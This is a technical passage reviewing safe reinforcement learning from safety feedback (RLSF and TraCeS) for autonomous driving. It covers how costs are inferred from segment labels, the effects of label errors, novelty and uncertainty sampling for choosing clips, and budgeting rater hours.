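An evaluator labels a three-step segment unsafe, and the estimated probabilities that each step is safe are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The likelihood loss is −ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9) = −ln 0.838 = 0.18. It is low because the estimates already imply that the middle step is probably unsafe, which explains the label. The surrogate loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 4.83, nearly all of it from the two steps that look safe.

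The two losses also change the estimates differently. The likelihood loss pushes the middle step towards "unsafe" eight times as hard as it pushes either outer step, measured at the network's output before conversion to a probability. The surrogate pushes each outer step 4.5 times as hard as the middle one, although in this segment the middle step should be pushed harder. To correct this, RLSF relies on the outer steps also appearing in safe segments, which push their estimates back up.

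Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, using the fact that $1-\prod p_t$ is always at least $\prod(1-p_t)$. A low surrogate loss therefore guarantees that the estimates fit the labels. But estimates can also fit the labels when the surrogate loss is high, as the example shows.

### Where the estimates end up

Suppose a particular step, meaning one combination of state and action, appears *g* times in safe segments and *b* times in unsafe ones. Its contribution to the surrogate loss is −*g* log *p* − *b* log(1 − *p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

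$$-\frac{g}{p}+\frac{b}{1-p}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

Chirra and colleagues write *p* as $d_g/(d_g+d_b)$, where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if *p* is below one half and 0 otherwise. The counts below are made up.

| Step | Safe segments | Unsafe segments | Estimate *p* | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
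| Follow the lorry at 50 m | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut in 5 m ahead of it | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return from the oncoming lane with plenty of room | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is wrong. Returning to the lane is safe in itself, but in this data it usually follows a bad overtake. A policy trained on this cost would receive an extra penalty for leaving the oncoming lane.

In their presentation slides, Chirra and colleagues say the method assumes that each safe state is labelled "safe" at least once. That isn't enough with a cut-off of one half, since the return to the lane was labelled "safe" ten times and still has a learned cost of 1. If the labels contain no errors, any step that appears in a safe segment must be safe, so the cost function could give it a cost of 0. But then a single mistaken label would permanently give an unsafe step a cost of 0. The cut-off of one half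 is less precise but tolerates mistakes.

For a given policy, the learned total cost exceeds the true total by the expected number of safe steps that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones (discounted, if γ is below 1). Chirra and colleagues expect more data or shorter segments to reduce this overcounting. Shorter segments do reduce it, but more data helps only if the misjudged steps then appear in safe segments a larger share of the time, because collecting ten times as many segments of the same kind does not change *g*/(*g* + *b*).

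### How long a segment can be

A simple model shows when the overcounting starts. Take a safe step in a segment of *k* steps, and suppose each of the other *k* − 1 steps is unsafe with probability *u*, independently of the rest. The segment is unsafe with probability

$$q = 1-(1-u)^{k-1}.$$

With enough labels, the learned cost of the safe step is 1 once *q* exceeds one half.

| Chance that any other step is unsafe | Segment length at which safe steps get a cost of 1 |
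|---|---|
| 0.1% | 694 steps |
| 1% | 70 steps |
| 5% | 15 steps |
| 20% | 5 steps |

Real violations tend to come in clusters, which can help by leaving more trajectories entirely safe. Suppose each trajectory has 1,000 steps and 1 per cent of all steps are unsafe. If the unsafe steps are spread at random, only about one trajectory in 23,000 is entirely safe. If they all fall in a tenth of the trajectories, nine in ten are entirely safe.

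Clustering may explain why RLSF worked with very long segments on seven of its benchmark tasks, where the evaluator gave one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. In these tasks a simulated robot has to stay within a boundary or below a speed limit. An untrained robot is presumably too slow to break a speed limit, so its first trajectories supply plenty of safe labels. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, RLSF earned 94 per cent of the reward of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true cost, and 0.05 per cent of its steps were unsafe. On Car Circle, in which a car-like robot circles inside a boundary, RLSF earned 65 per cent of the reward of the best such run.

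Small obstacles make longer segments harder to use. In Goal and Push, a robot has to reach a target or push a box to one, and it touches obstacles only briefly. Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments on Goal and found far more overcounting than on Circle, along with a large drop in performance. They used *k* = 1 in the main experiments on Goal and Push.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, reran RLSF and found it much too cautious. On Goal, with a cost threshold of 20, RLSF had a reward of 5.8 and a cost of 8.2, compared with 23.5 and 20.7 for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. On Button, a harder task with moving obstacles, RLSF's reward was negative and its cost was about a tenth of the threshold. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that RLSF overestimates cost when it learns from segment labels. They used different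 thresholds from the original paper, so this is not an exact replication, but Chirra and colleagues' results on Goal were close to those with the true cost when every step was labelled.

### The driving experiments labelled every moment

All of RLSF's driving experiments used segments of one step (*k* = 1), so the script labelled each step separately. Chirra and colleagues explain that a randomly initialised policy was so unsafe in Driver that an evaluator would have labelled every long segment unsafe, making the cost impossible to infer. If each step independently has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, a 100-step Driver trajectory is entirely safe about twice in ten billion attempts.

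With *k* = 1, the product has only one factor, so the likelihood loss and the surrogate loss are identical and there is no credit to assign. The driving experiments show that a network can learn a cost function from labelled moments and that a policy can train on it, but they don't test how RLSF learns from longer stretches. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point because it mentions realistic driving and then attributes the results to "solely" trajectory-level feedback, though Chirra and colleagues list the need for state-level labels as a limitation.

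In the blocked-road scenario, the script labelled an average of 6,242 trajectories, producing about 624,000 labels. One person would need 295 hours to produce that many at 1.7 seconds per frame, the rate Kazantzidis and colleagues measured for their racing game.

A better starting policy should allow longer segments. If a policy has first learned to imitate recorded drivers and only 1 per cent of its steps are unsafe, segments can be up to 69 steps long under the simple model. Researchers could start with short segments and lengthen them as the policy improves, keeping the share of unsafe labels well below half. This suggestion is based only on the arithmetic and would need testing on driving.

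### What the safety guarantee assumes

Because the bias described above only adds cost, Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy meeting the threshold under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. An unsafe step makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so it never appears in a safe segment. Its *g* and its estimate are therefore both 0, and its learned cost is 1. The learned cost of every step is then at least its true cost, so the total learned cost is at least the total true cost.

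The argument is valid, but it needs three things that a road-driving system won't have:

- **A label for every state.** If no trajectory includes an overtake before a blind bend, *g* and *b* are both 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The network will still produce a number, based on whatever situations it treats as similar. Chirra and colleagues state this assumption openly, calling the feedback "sufficient".
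- **An exact fit.** Positions and speeds vary continuously, so almost no state occurs twice, and the network has to generalise from nearby ones. Suppose a gap below 10 metres is unsafe. A network that can't separate 9.5 metres from 10.5 may give both a cost of 0 if it has seen mostly safe examples around that distance.
- **Labels without errors.** One mistaken "safe" label is enough to break the claim that an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment.

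The policy must also meet the threshold under the learned cost, which PPO-Lagrangian doesn't ensure. On Car Goal, for example, RLSF's average true cost was 41.25, above the threshold of 40. The learned cost may not be the cause, because the best run with the true cost also exceeded the threshold, at 41.67.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Let *m* be the share of unsafe segments that the evaluator wrongly labels safe. Every segment containing an unsafe step is unsafe, so the step receives the label "safe" with probability *m*. With enough labels, the step's learned cost is wrong only if *m* exceeds one half.

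For a safe step, the probability of the label "unsafe" is

$$q(1-m) + (1-q)f.$$

False alarms add to the overcounting. When 1 per cent of other steps are unsafe, safe steps start to get a cost of 1 once segments reach 70 steps with perfect labels, 60 steps with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and 48 steps with a rate of 20 per cent. Missed dangers reduce the overcounting, so this segment length rises to 99 steps when 20 per cent of unsafe segments are missed and there are no false alarms.

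With enough labels, a rater who misses one danger in five at random therefore does little harm to RLSF. But raters miss some kinds of danger more often than others. Most may overlook an oncoming car that is still 400 metres away, or a half-second near miss in the middle of a long clip. In those situations *m* can exceed one half, and then the learned cost settles at 0 however many labels the researchers collect.

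With errors included, the bias has two parts:

$$J^{\hat c}(\pi)-J^{c}(\pi)=F(\pi)-M(\pi).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the learned cost and *c* the true one. *F* is the expected number of safe steps that the learned cost counts as unsafe, and *M* is the expected number of unsafe steps that it counts as safe. The guarantee holds only if *M* is no larger than *F*. Suppose that on each trip a policy takes three unsafe steps, all of a kind that raters miss, and one safe step that the learned cost counts as unsafe. Its true cost is 3 and its learned cost is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, so it appears to meet a threshold of 1.

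Training makes *M* worse than it would appear from a random sample of driving. Pulling out in front of distant traffic earns the policy reward for progress, and the learned cost function does not penalise it, so training favours it.

### Adding slack to the threshold

Overcounting makes policies too cautious, so Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the threshold from $c_{max}$ to $c_{max}+\delta$. A policy that stays within the raised threshold is still safe if the three assumptions hold and δ is no larger than *b*, the total amount by which the learned cost exceeds the true cost. They tried several values of δ on Car Circle, where overcounting was relatively high, and larger values gave better results.

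Nobody knows *b* in advance, and it differs between policies because each one visits different misjudged steps. In the example of the car behind the lorry, the threshold is 1. If the patient overtake has one unsafe step on average and the learned cost also counts four safe steps by mistake, its learned cost is 5, so allowing it requires δ = 4. The same δ would allow a brisker overtake with five truly unsafe steps and no misjudged ones, because its learned cost is also 5.

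A more careful way to choose δ would be to estimate *b* for the current policy by having the evaluator label every step in a small sample of its trajectories and comparing those labels with the learned cost. This would have to be repeated as the policy changes, so it may be simpler to add the new step labels to the training data and correct the cost function directly.

### Costs learned from comparisons

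Feedback that ranks trajectories can produce the opposite error. Suppose nine trajectories each have a true cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a threshold of 25. If the tenth had a cost of 40, the average would be 13. The ranking and the safe-or-unsafe labels are the same in both cases, with nine trajectories below the threshold and one above it.

Li and colleagues argue that this matters because safety costs often have a long upper tail. A robot that hits one obstacle, for example, is likely to hit more soon afterwards. A cost function fitted with the Bradley-Terry model tends to spread its values more evenly on both sides of the limit, so it underestimates the average cost. In their tests, policies trained on such a cost function exceeded the limit on all three navigation tasks, with costs of 27.0 against a limit of 20, 41.9 against 35 and 50.8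 against 40.

Their remedy changes the loss for unsafe trajectories so that training pushes the learned cost past the limit plus a margin, rather than just above the limit. With a margin of 1, the costs on the same three tasks fell to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5, and the policies kept most of the reward. On the two tasks used to test different margins, 0.1 was too small and 2 made the policies too cautious.

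The method works well in these tests, but the labels don't indicate how bad an unsafe trajectory was, so the margin is a guess at severity. Li and colleagues adjust the margin during policy training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share in new labels. This corrects the predicted number of unsafe trajectories rather than their severity. They also assume that the feedback has no errors.

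### Step credits in TraCeS

RLSF's cost depends only on the current state and action, so it can't represent a danger that builds up over time. For example, two lane changes may each be safe alone but reckless within three seconds of each other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) allows for this by assuming only that an unsafe trajectory contains an unsafe stretch of one or more steps.

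TraCeS also takes history into account. Low and colleagues assume that a hidden cost for bad driving adds up along the trajectory, and that the evaluator rejects the trajectory once the total passes a hidden limit, so later good driving can't undo a violation. Neither RLSF nor TraCeS requires a known cost function, but TraCeS also doesn't require a known limit.

Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that the trajectory has not yet violated the limit after step *t*. The credit of a step is the factor by which it changes that probability:

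$$\kappa_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_T=\kappa_1\kappa_2\cdots\kappa_T,$$

with $P_0 = 1$. The product works because each numerator cancels the next denominator. A credit near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a credit near 0 means that it added a lot. The step's cost is $-\log \kappa_t$, which is zero for a credit of 1 and grows as the credit falls. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is the form that PPO-Lagrangian needs.

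The threshold comes from *d*, the share of trajectories that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues mostly use *d* = 0.9, so the average total cost may be at most −ln 0.9 = 0.105. For a trajectory with three steps:

| Step | Credit | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.485 | 0.020 |

The total is 0.723, almost seven times the threshold, and 96 per cent of it comes from the second step. If every trajectory looked like this, training would push the policy away from what it does in that step.

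A small recurrent network computes the credits. It keeps a summary of the trajectory so far, updates it at each step and compares the old and new versions. The policy also receives the summary, because the same action can have a different cost after a different history. The network produces a range of values for each credit, and the width of that range helps to select which trajectories to label. Costs are capped at 7 per step to keep training stable.

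TraCeS trains this network on the likelihood loss that RLSF abandoned. Summing logarithms avoids some of the numerical problems, as does the cap. Labels partway through a trajectory also help. In most of the tests, each labelled trajectory has a checkpoint every 20 steps, with a label that covers all the steps so far. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. A trajectory of 1,000 steps therefore has 50 labels, although an evaluator who knows that violations are permanent only has to mark the first checkpoint that fails. For driving, a rater could supply the same information by marking the first unsafe moment, if the tolerance for unsafe steps is zero.

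The credits don't recover the true cost of each step. If the hidden limit allows 25 unsafe steps, the learned cost tends to peak around the step where the total passes 25, even if the earlier unsafe steps were just as bad. Low and colleagues fairly describe the credits as useful signals for control, but an engineer who used them to explain a rejected overtake might blame the last second of tailgating and ignore the 25 seconds before it.

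### What an acceptance rate of 0.9 means

The threshold is stricter than its name suggests. Low and colleagues want the average probability of no violation to be at least *d*, but PPO-Lagrangian limits the average of a sum of logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[P_T] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log P_T] \;\ge\; \log d.$$

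Meeting the second inequality therefore guarantees the first, but the second is stricter. Suppose nine trips in ten have a probability of 1 and the tenth has a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.901, which satisfies the first inequality for *d* = 0.9. The average cost is 4.6/10 = 0.46, more than four times the threshold in the second inequality, which would allow only about one such bad trip in 44.

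This caution depends on accurate estimates. If the network gives a dangerous trip a 0.99 probability of being safe, its cost is only 0.01 and the inequality offers no protection.

Road driving would also need a far higher *d*, since a car that drives unacceptably on one trip in ten, or even one in 44, is useless. At *d* = 0.9999, the threshold is 0.0001 per trip, so small errors in the credits would decide whether a policy passes. After pretraining, the network correctly predicted 89 to 97 per cent of the labels on trajectories outside its training data. Low and colleagues continue to refine the network during training, but they tested no value of *d* above 0.99.

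### TraCeS against RLSF

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 robot tasks that involve running, walking or circling within limits. None of them is a road-driving test. A script labelled the trajectories, and the true cost threshold was 25 in every task. TraCeS kept its average cost below that threshold on all 12. The comparison with RLSF covers only the eight tasks that RLSF's published code supports. Each cost and reward in the table is an average over eight training runs.

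| Task | RLSF: reward | RLSF: cost | RLSF: labelled trajectories | TraCeS: reward | TraCeS: cost | TraCeS: labelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 3,244 | 43.2 | 16.2 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 39.9 | 2.6 | 3,422 | 41.1 | 19.8 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 7,479 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 7,601 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 2,221 | 5.8 | 9,036 | 2,885 | 19.5 | 4,657 |
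| HalfCheetah | 2,469 | 0.5 | 4,349 | 2,373 | 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,578 | 20.4 | 6,690 | 1,611 | 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and needed fewer labelled trajectories on six. It was clearly better on the two CarCircle tasks, with a lower cost, a higher reward and fewer labels. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward with a cost near zero, but it used more labels.

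RLSF needed fewer labels on both PointCircle tasks. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 3,000 labelled trajectories on these tasks, its rewards (40.6 and 39.9) were about the same as RLSF's, but its costs were 15.5 and 22.2, compared with 1.6 and 2.6 for RLSF. They present this as evidence of label efficiency, although RLSF did better on safety in both tasks.

The labels may also have put RLSF at a disadvantage. RLSF's guarantee assumes that one unsafe step is enough for a stretch to be labelled unsafe, but Low and colleagues gave both methods labels that turn to "unsafe" only when the total cost has passed 25. This breaks the assumption, because the first 25 unsafe steps can appear in stretches labelled safe, and later safe steps appear in stretches labelled unsafe. However, RLSF was given the threshold and TraCeS wasn't.

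TraCeS also depends on its checkpoints, because a single "accept" or "reject" is often not enough for a long trajectory. Low and colleagues tested it on four tasks, using 5,000 trajectories with a single label at the end of each. The average cost stayed below 25 on two tasks but was 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah.

### Noisy labels and a human test

Low and colleagues imitated unreliable evaluators by randomly flipping a share of the labels, and trained on 1,000 labelled trajectories. The table gives the resulting average costs, again with a true threshold of 25.

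| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The TraCeS paper concludes that the cost stays "near or below" the threshold with up to 10 per cent of labels wrong. This is true of three of the four tasks, but on Hopper the cost was 36 per cent over the threshold with only 5 per cent wrong. With 20 per cent wrong, the cost exceeded the threshold on three of the four tasks, and the reward on AntRun fell by more than a third. Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones, because correct labels on similar trajectories can outweigh them. A danger that every rater overlooks would be a bigger problem for TraCeS, as it is for RLSF.

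In the only human test, which was small, one person watched HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and labelled a trajectory as a violation if the robot fell within 150 steps. Low and colleagues switched off the reward for running, so the policy learned from the labels alone. Each method had three training runs, with 100 labelled trajectories per run. The person then judged ten new trajectories from each run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed up in 67 per cent of trajectories with TraCeS, 50 per cent with RLSF and 33 per cent with a simpler network that estimates a cost and a threshold directly.

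With 30 trajectories per method, the counts are 20, 15 and 10, and the gap of five between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance. Falling over is also much easier to judge than the safety of an overtake. A comparable driving test would give both methods the same human labels on lane changes and overtakes, including reckless ones that ended well, and check whether the learned cost rises when the car pulls out.

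## Choosing which trajectories to label

Training produces far more driving than people can judge, so RLSF and TraCeS request labels for only some of the rollouts. Chirra and colleagues still used a great many labels in their driving experiments. The table gives the average number of trajectories per training run, with 100 steps per trajectory and one label per step. The hours in the table are hypothetical because a script gave the labels.

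| Scenario | Trajectories | Labels | Hours at 1 second per label | Hours at 10 seconds per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | 6,242 | 624,000 | 173 | 17 |
| Overtake with oncoming traffic | 2,912 | 291,000 | 81 | 8 |
| Lane change | 3,511 | 351,000 | 98 | 10 |

The label counts are slightly too high, since an episode ends early if the car crashes or reaches the end of the road. But a person would probably take more than one second per label.

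The last column assumes a single label for each whole trajectory, which RLSF couldn't use here because its early driving was almost never entirely safe. Where a single label works, it reduces labelling more than careful selection does. It cuts the number of labels a hundredfold, whereas Chirra and colleagues put the number of labelled trajectories in the thousands with selection and around ten thousand without it. In Goal, the task in which a robot avoids small obstacles, one version needed 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps, with a label for each step. At one second per label, the labelling would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

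### Choosing unfamiliar driving

RLSF selects trajectories by novelty sampling, on the theory that a network makes more mistakes in states it hasn't trained on. Chirra and colleagues checked this and found that their cost network was less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each state *s* into a code of *n* plus and minus signs.
2. Look up how often that code occurs in the trajectories the evaluator has already labelled.
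3. If at least *e* steps of the new trajectory have a count of zero, send the trajectory to the evaluator.
4. Add the codes of all its steps to the counts.

The codes come from SimHash, which Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, had used to reward simulated agents for reaching unfamiliar states. The formula is

$$\phi(s) = \text{sgn}(As),$$

where *A* is a matrix of random numbers with *n* rows. Each row divides the possible states into two halves, and the sign shows which half a state is in. If the angle between two states is θ, they have the same code with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^n$. Similar states therefore tend to share a code, and a larger *n* makes finer distinctions.

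In this example, a state has two numbers, the gap to the car ahead in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. The rows of *A* are (1, −3) and (1, −8), so the signs show whether the time to collision is above 3 seconds and whether it is above 8 seconds. A trajectory needs *e* = 2 unseen steps.

| Trajectory | Gap and closing speed at each step | Codes | Unseen steps | Labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
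| 1 | 40 m at 2, 38 m at 2, 36 m at 2 | ++, ++, ++ | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 50 m at 3, 47 m at 3, 44 m at 3 | ++, ++, ++ | 0 | No |
| 3 | 18 m at 2, 16 m at 6, 10 m at 5 | ++, −−, −− | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 100 m at 30, 70 m at 30, 40 m at 30 | +−, −−, −− | 1 | No |

Skipping the second trajectory is sensible because it closely resembles the first, but skipping the fourth is a bad mistake. The fourth has the same code as the third, which was a gentle approach in slow traffic. By the last step of the fourth, however, the car would have to brake at more than 11 m/s² to avoid a crash, which most cars can't do even on a dry road.

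Adding rows would separate many such cases, but not all. SimHash compares only the directions of two states, so a 10-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second always has the same code as a 60-metre gap closing at 30. The first requires braking at 1.25 m/s² and the second at 7.5. Subtracting the average from each number before hashing would separate the two states, but RLSF hashes the states as they are.

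(Line 8 of the printed algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round. It selects trajectories whose states have counts above zero, and since every count starts at zero, the evaluator would never receive anything to label. The text of the paper gives the correct rule.)

### How well novelty sampling works

Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with four alternatives that need a fixed budget of trajectories to label. Two chose trajectories at random, and two chose those with the highest average entropy, a measure of the cost network's uncertainty. One version of each labelled the same number of trajectories in every round, while the other labelled fewer as training went on. Entropy did better than random choice, and the decreasing schedule did better than the constant one. Novelty sampling did better than all four and used about 1,950 trajectories, compared with their budget of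 2,000.

This is encouraging, but each method had only three training runs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which trajectories are labeled from the effect of when they are labeled. Novelty sampling selects fewer trajectories as the policy settles into familiar driving. In a fairer test, random sampling would select the same number of trajectories in each round as novelty sampling did.

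Averaging the entropy also puts that method at a disadvantage when danger is brief. If *p* is the estimated probability that a step is safe, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest at *p* = 0.5. Suppose a 100-step trajectory contains a near miss, with *p* = 0.5 for two steps and 0.99 for the rest. Its average entropy is 0.07. An uneventful trajectory with *p* = 0.95 throughout has an average of 0.20, so the method would choose it first. Ranking trajectories by their most uncertain step would avoid this.

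*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests feedback only on the most uncertain state-action pairs after each episode. This could considerably reduce the amount of labeling needed for driving. If only ten of a trajectory's 100 steps are unfamiliar or uncertain, there is little reason to label the other 90, although a person would still have to watch the steps leading up to those ten.

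### Too many actors, or only camera images

Novelty sampling becomes less useful as the state grows. Suppose a state describes 50 other road users with four numbers each, and all 200 numbers are either 1 or −1. A cyclist moves from the kerb into the ego vehicle's lane, which changes one number from −1 to 1. This rotates the state vector by only 8 degrees, so a code with ten signs stays the same 63 per cent of the time. A code with 64 signs would usually change when the cyclist moved, but it would also change whenever a parked car was in a slightly different place, so almost every trajectory would count as novel.

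Camera images are harder to group by similarity, because two pictures of the same danger can differ in nearly every pixel. Tang and colleagues warned that SimHash may not group raw images sensibly and trained a network to compress them first. Chirra and colleagues found no benefit from such compression, but their result is weak evidence about camera images because Driver supplies positions and speeds directly.

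Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, used a better measure of novelty for software that detects vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans. They estimated how rare each object was from the detector's internal features, and people then labelled the rarest objects. Labelling 3 per cent of the remaining data improved detection of rare objects by about 31 per cent. The same approach should work for stretches of driving, using the internal features of a planner or a cost network, but an unusual sequence of decisions is harder to recognise as rare than an unusual-looking vehicle.

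None of these measures accounts for danger, so a car driving past an unusual fountain may score as highly as one pulling out in front of a lorry.

### Choosing uncertain driving

Low and colleagues use the range of costs that TraCeS predicts for each step to rank trajectories by their coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the total cost divided by its mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \text{Var}[C_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[C_t]}.$$

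Here $C_t$ is the predicted cost of step *t*. The evaluator labels the trajectories with the highest values.

Dividing by the mean favours trajectories that the network predicts are safe. Suppose one trajectory has a mean cost of 0.02 and a spread of 0.03, giving a coefficient of 1.5, while another has a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.50, giving 0.71. In TraCeS, these means correspond to probabilities of about 98 and 50 per cent that no violation occurs. The first trajectory ranks higher, although the network's prediction gives almost no indication of whether the second is acceptable. Labelling the first could reveal a danger that the network missed, but will usually confirm the prediction.

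Low and colleagues compared this ranking with random selection on their 12 robot tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run and a cost limit of 25. The ranking kept the average cost below the limit on all 12 tasks. Random selection exceeded it on two, averaging 31.1 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 30.8 on BallRun, in which a ball has to stay between two boundaries. The Hopper runs varied so much that the excess could be chance, but the BallRun result is clearer. On the other ten tasks, each method had the lower cost on five, though the ranking earned more reward on eight. Overall, the ranking seems to help, but only modestly.

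The 1,000 trajectories also don't include the existing labelled dataset that Low and colleagues used to pretrain the network. A team working on overtaking may have no such dataset. Without pretraining, TraCeS still stayed below the limit on the four tasks tested, but it earned less reward than in the main experiments.

A more serious problem is that the network's prediction can be wrong even when its range is narrow. If every overtake in the training data was safe and took place on a straight road, the network may predict a low cost with a narrow range for an overtake before a blind bend. That trajectory would then not be selected for labelling. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their score isn't an ensemble estimate, which would compare the predictions of several separately trained networks. Chirra and colleagues avoided ensembles because they require extra training.

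An ensemble would catch some of these cases, but its networks also disagree about cases that more labels won't settle. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects, for which the detector lacks examples, from hard ones, for which the evidence is ambiguous. They improved their ensemble's selections by removing objects that had few laser points or were more than 50 metres away. Using that filter for overtaking would be a mistake, because it would remove the oncoming car 400 metres away that determines whether the overtake is safe. A better approach would be to stop requesting labels for a type of situation once several raters have judged it and still disagree.

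### Searching for dangerous scenes

Selecting trajectories by novelty or uncertainty can only draw on driving that the policy has produced. Chirra and colleagues describe how this can hide a mistake in the learned cost. If the cost is too high for some kind of driving, such as overtaking, the policy avoids it, and raters get no new examples whose labels could correct the cost.

A team can instead search for particular dangers. Xu and colleagues did this for WOD-E2E, keeping about 0.03 per cent of 6.4 million miles of driving. They used automatic rules to find events such as vehicles cutting in aggressively, overtakes on narrow roads and cyclists losing control. The rules relied on software that had already detected and tracked the other road users and predicted their movements. The team used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for some unusual objects.

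The human review that followed showed which of the selected scenes were worth keeping, but not how many good scenes the rules missed. Checking this would require watching many rejected miles. If one in 10,000 of those miles contained a useful scene, the rules would have missed about 640 useful miles, but a reviewer who watched 10,000 rejected miles at random would find only one on average. Rules that depend on detection software will also tend to miss objects the software fails to detect. *VLMine* (2024) reduces that dependence by having a vision-language model describe each image in keywords and then selecting the images with rare keywords. This method would find a sofa on the road more readily than a badly timed overtake, because images of the overtake may show only ordinary cars.

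In a simulator, the search can use rules that would be too crude for a cost function. For example, a program could flag every overtake that starts with less than 1.5 times the clear road it needs. Many of these will be acceptable, but the raters still decide the label, so flagging them only wastes some of the raters' time. The simulator can also start new rollouts from flagged scenes, adding a hidden cyclist or making an oncoming car faster.

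Adding many dangerous scenes can distort a cost learned from longer segments. In the earlier example, following a lorry at 50 metres appeared in 90 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, so RLSF gave it a cost of 0. If a search adds 70 reckless overtakes that all begin behind a lorry, the counts become 90 safe and 100 unsafe, and its cost rises to 1. The team should add safe overtakes that begin the same way, or label the steps separately.

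### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Suppose a team has 100 rater hours, and answering the questions about a clip takes one minute. That is enough for 6,000 ratings, or 3,000 clips with two raters each. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Clips | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips, kept aside for testing | 20% | 600 |
| Random clips, for training | 20% | 600 |
| Clips from a search for danger | 40% | 1,200 |
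| Novel or uncertain clips | 20% | 600 |

Nobody has tested these shares on driving. The search gets the largest share because dangerous lane changes and overtakes are rare and the team already knows some of what to look for. Random clips are less efficient, but they can reveal dangers nobody thought to search for.

Early rounds should contain more of the random clips. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) cites evidence that typical examples help most when there are few labels, while unusual ones help more later. After each round, the team can count how often the raters disagreed with the learned cost. If they disagreed on 30 of 200 clips from the search but only 5 of 100 novel clips, the next round should include more clips from the search.

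It would be risky to wait for training to stall before requesting more labels, as *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes for robots with a limited feedback budget, because a policy that has learned to overtake recklessly may be improving quickly on its own reward. The team should instead keep about a quarter of the training clips for the last rounds, when the policy is closest to the one that will drive. If raters still contradict the learned cost in one in ten randomly chosen clips at that point, the team needs more rater hours or an easier task, such as lane changes without oncoming traffic.

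## Training the driving policy on the feedback

A training algorithm can turn ratings into a cost that the driving policy must keep below a limit, a reward for it to increase, or pairs of better and worse actions for it to learn from. Researchers have tried all three on driving, mostly in simulators or on recordings, and often with a program instead of human raters.

### The RLSF loop

RLSF trains the cost function and the policy together. Each round has five steps:

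1. The current policy drives a fixed number of trajectories, and the simulator records the rewards.
2. The evaluator labels the trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states.
3. The cost network trains on random batches drawn from all the labels so far.
4. The network assigns a cost of 0 or 1 to every step of the new trajectories, including those the evaluator didn't see.
5. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the rewards and these costs.

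The evaluator works between rounds, so they never have to interrupt the driving. Chirra and colleagues expect the loop to correct costs that are too low. If the network gives a risky manoeuvre a cost of 0, the policy will try it, and the evaluator can then label it unsafe. But this works only while the manoeuvre is unfamiliar, because novelty sampling favours unfamiliar trajectories. If the evaluator wrongly labels the first few risky overtakes safe, the sampling may not select similar ones again, and the mistake stays in the data.

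Training also requires keeping the labels from earlier rounds. When Chirra and colleagues kept only 100,000 steps of feedback, or about two rounds, the policy became too cautious. They suspect that the network lost what it had learned from earlier examples and overestimated the cost of some situations, so the policy avoided them.

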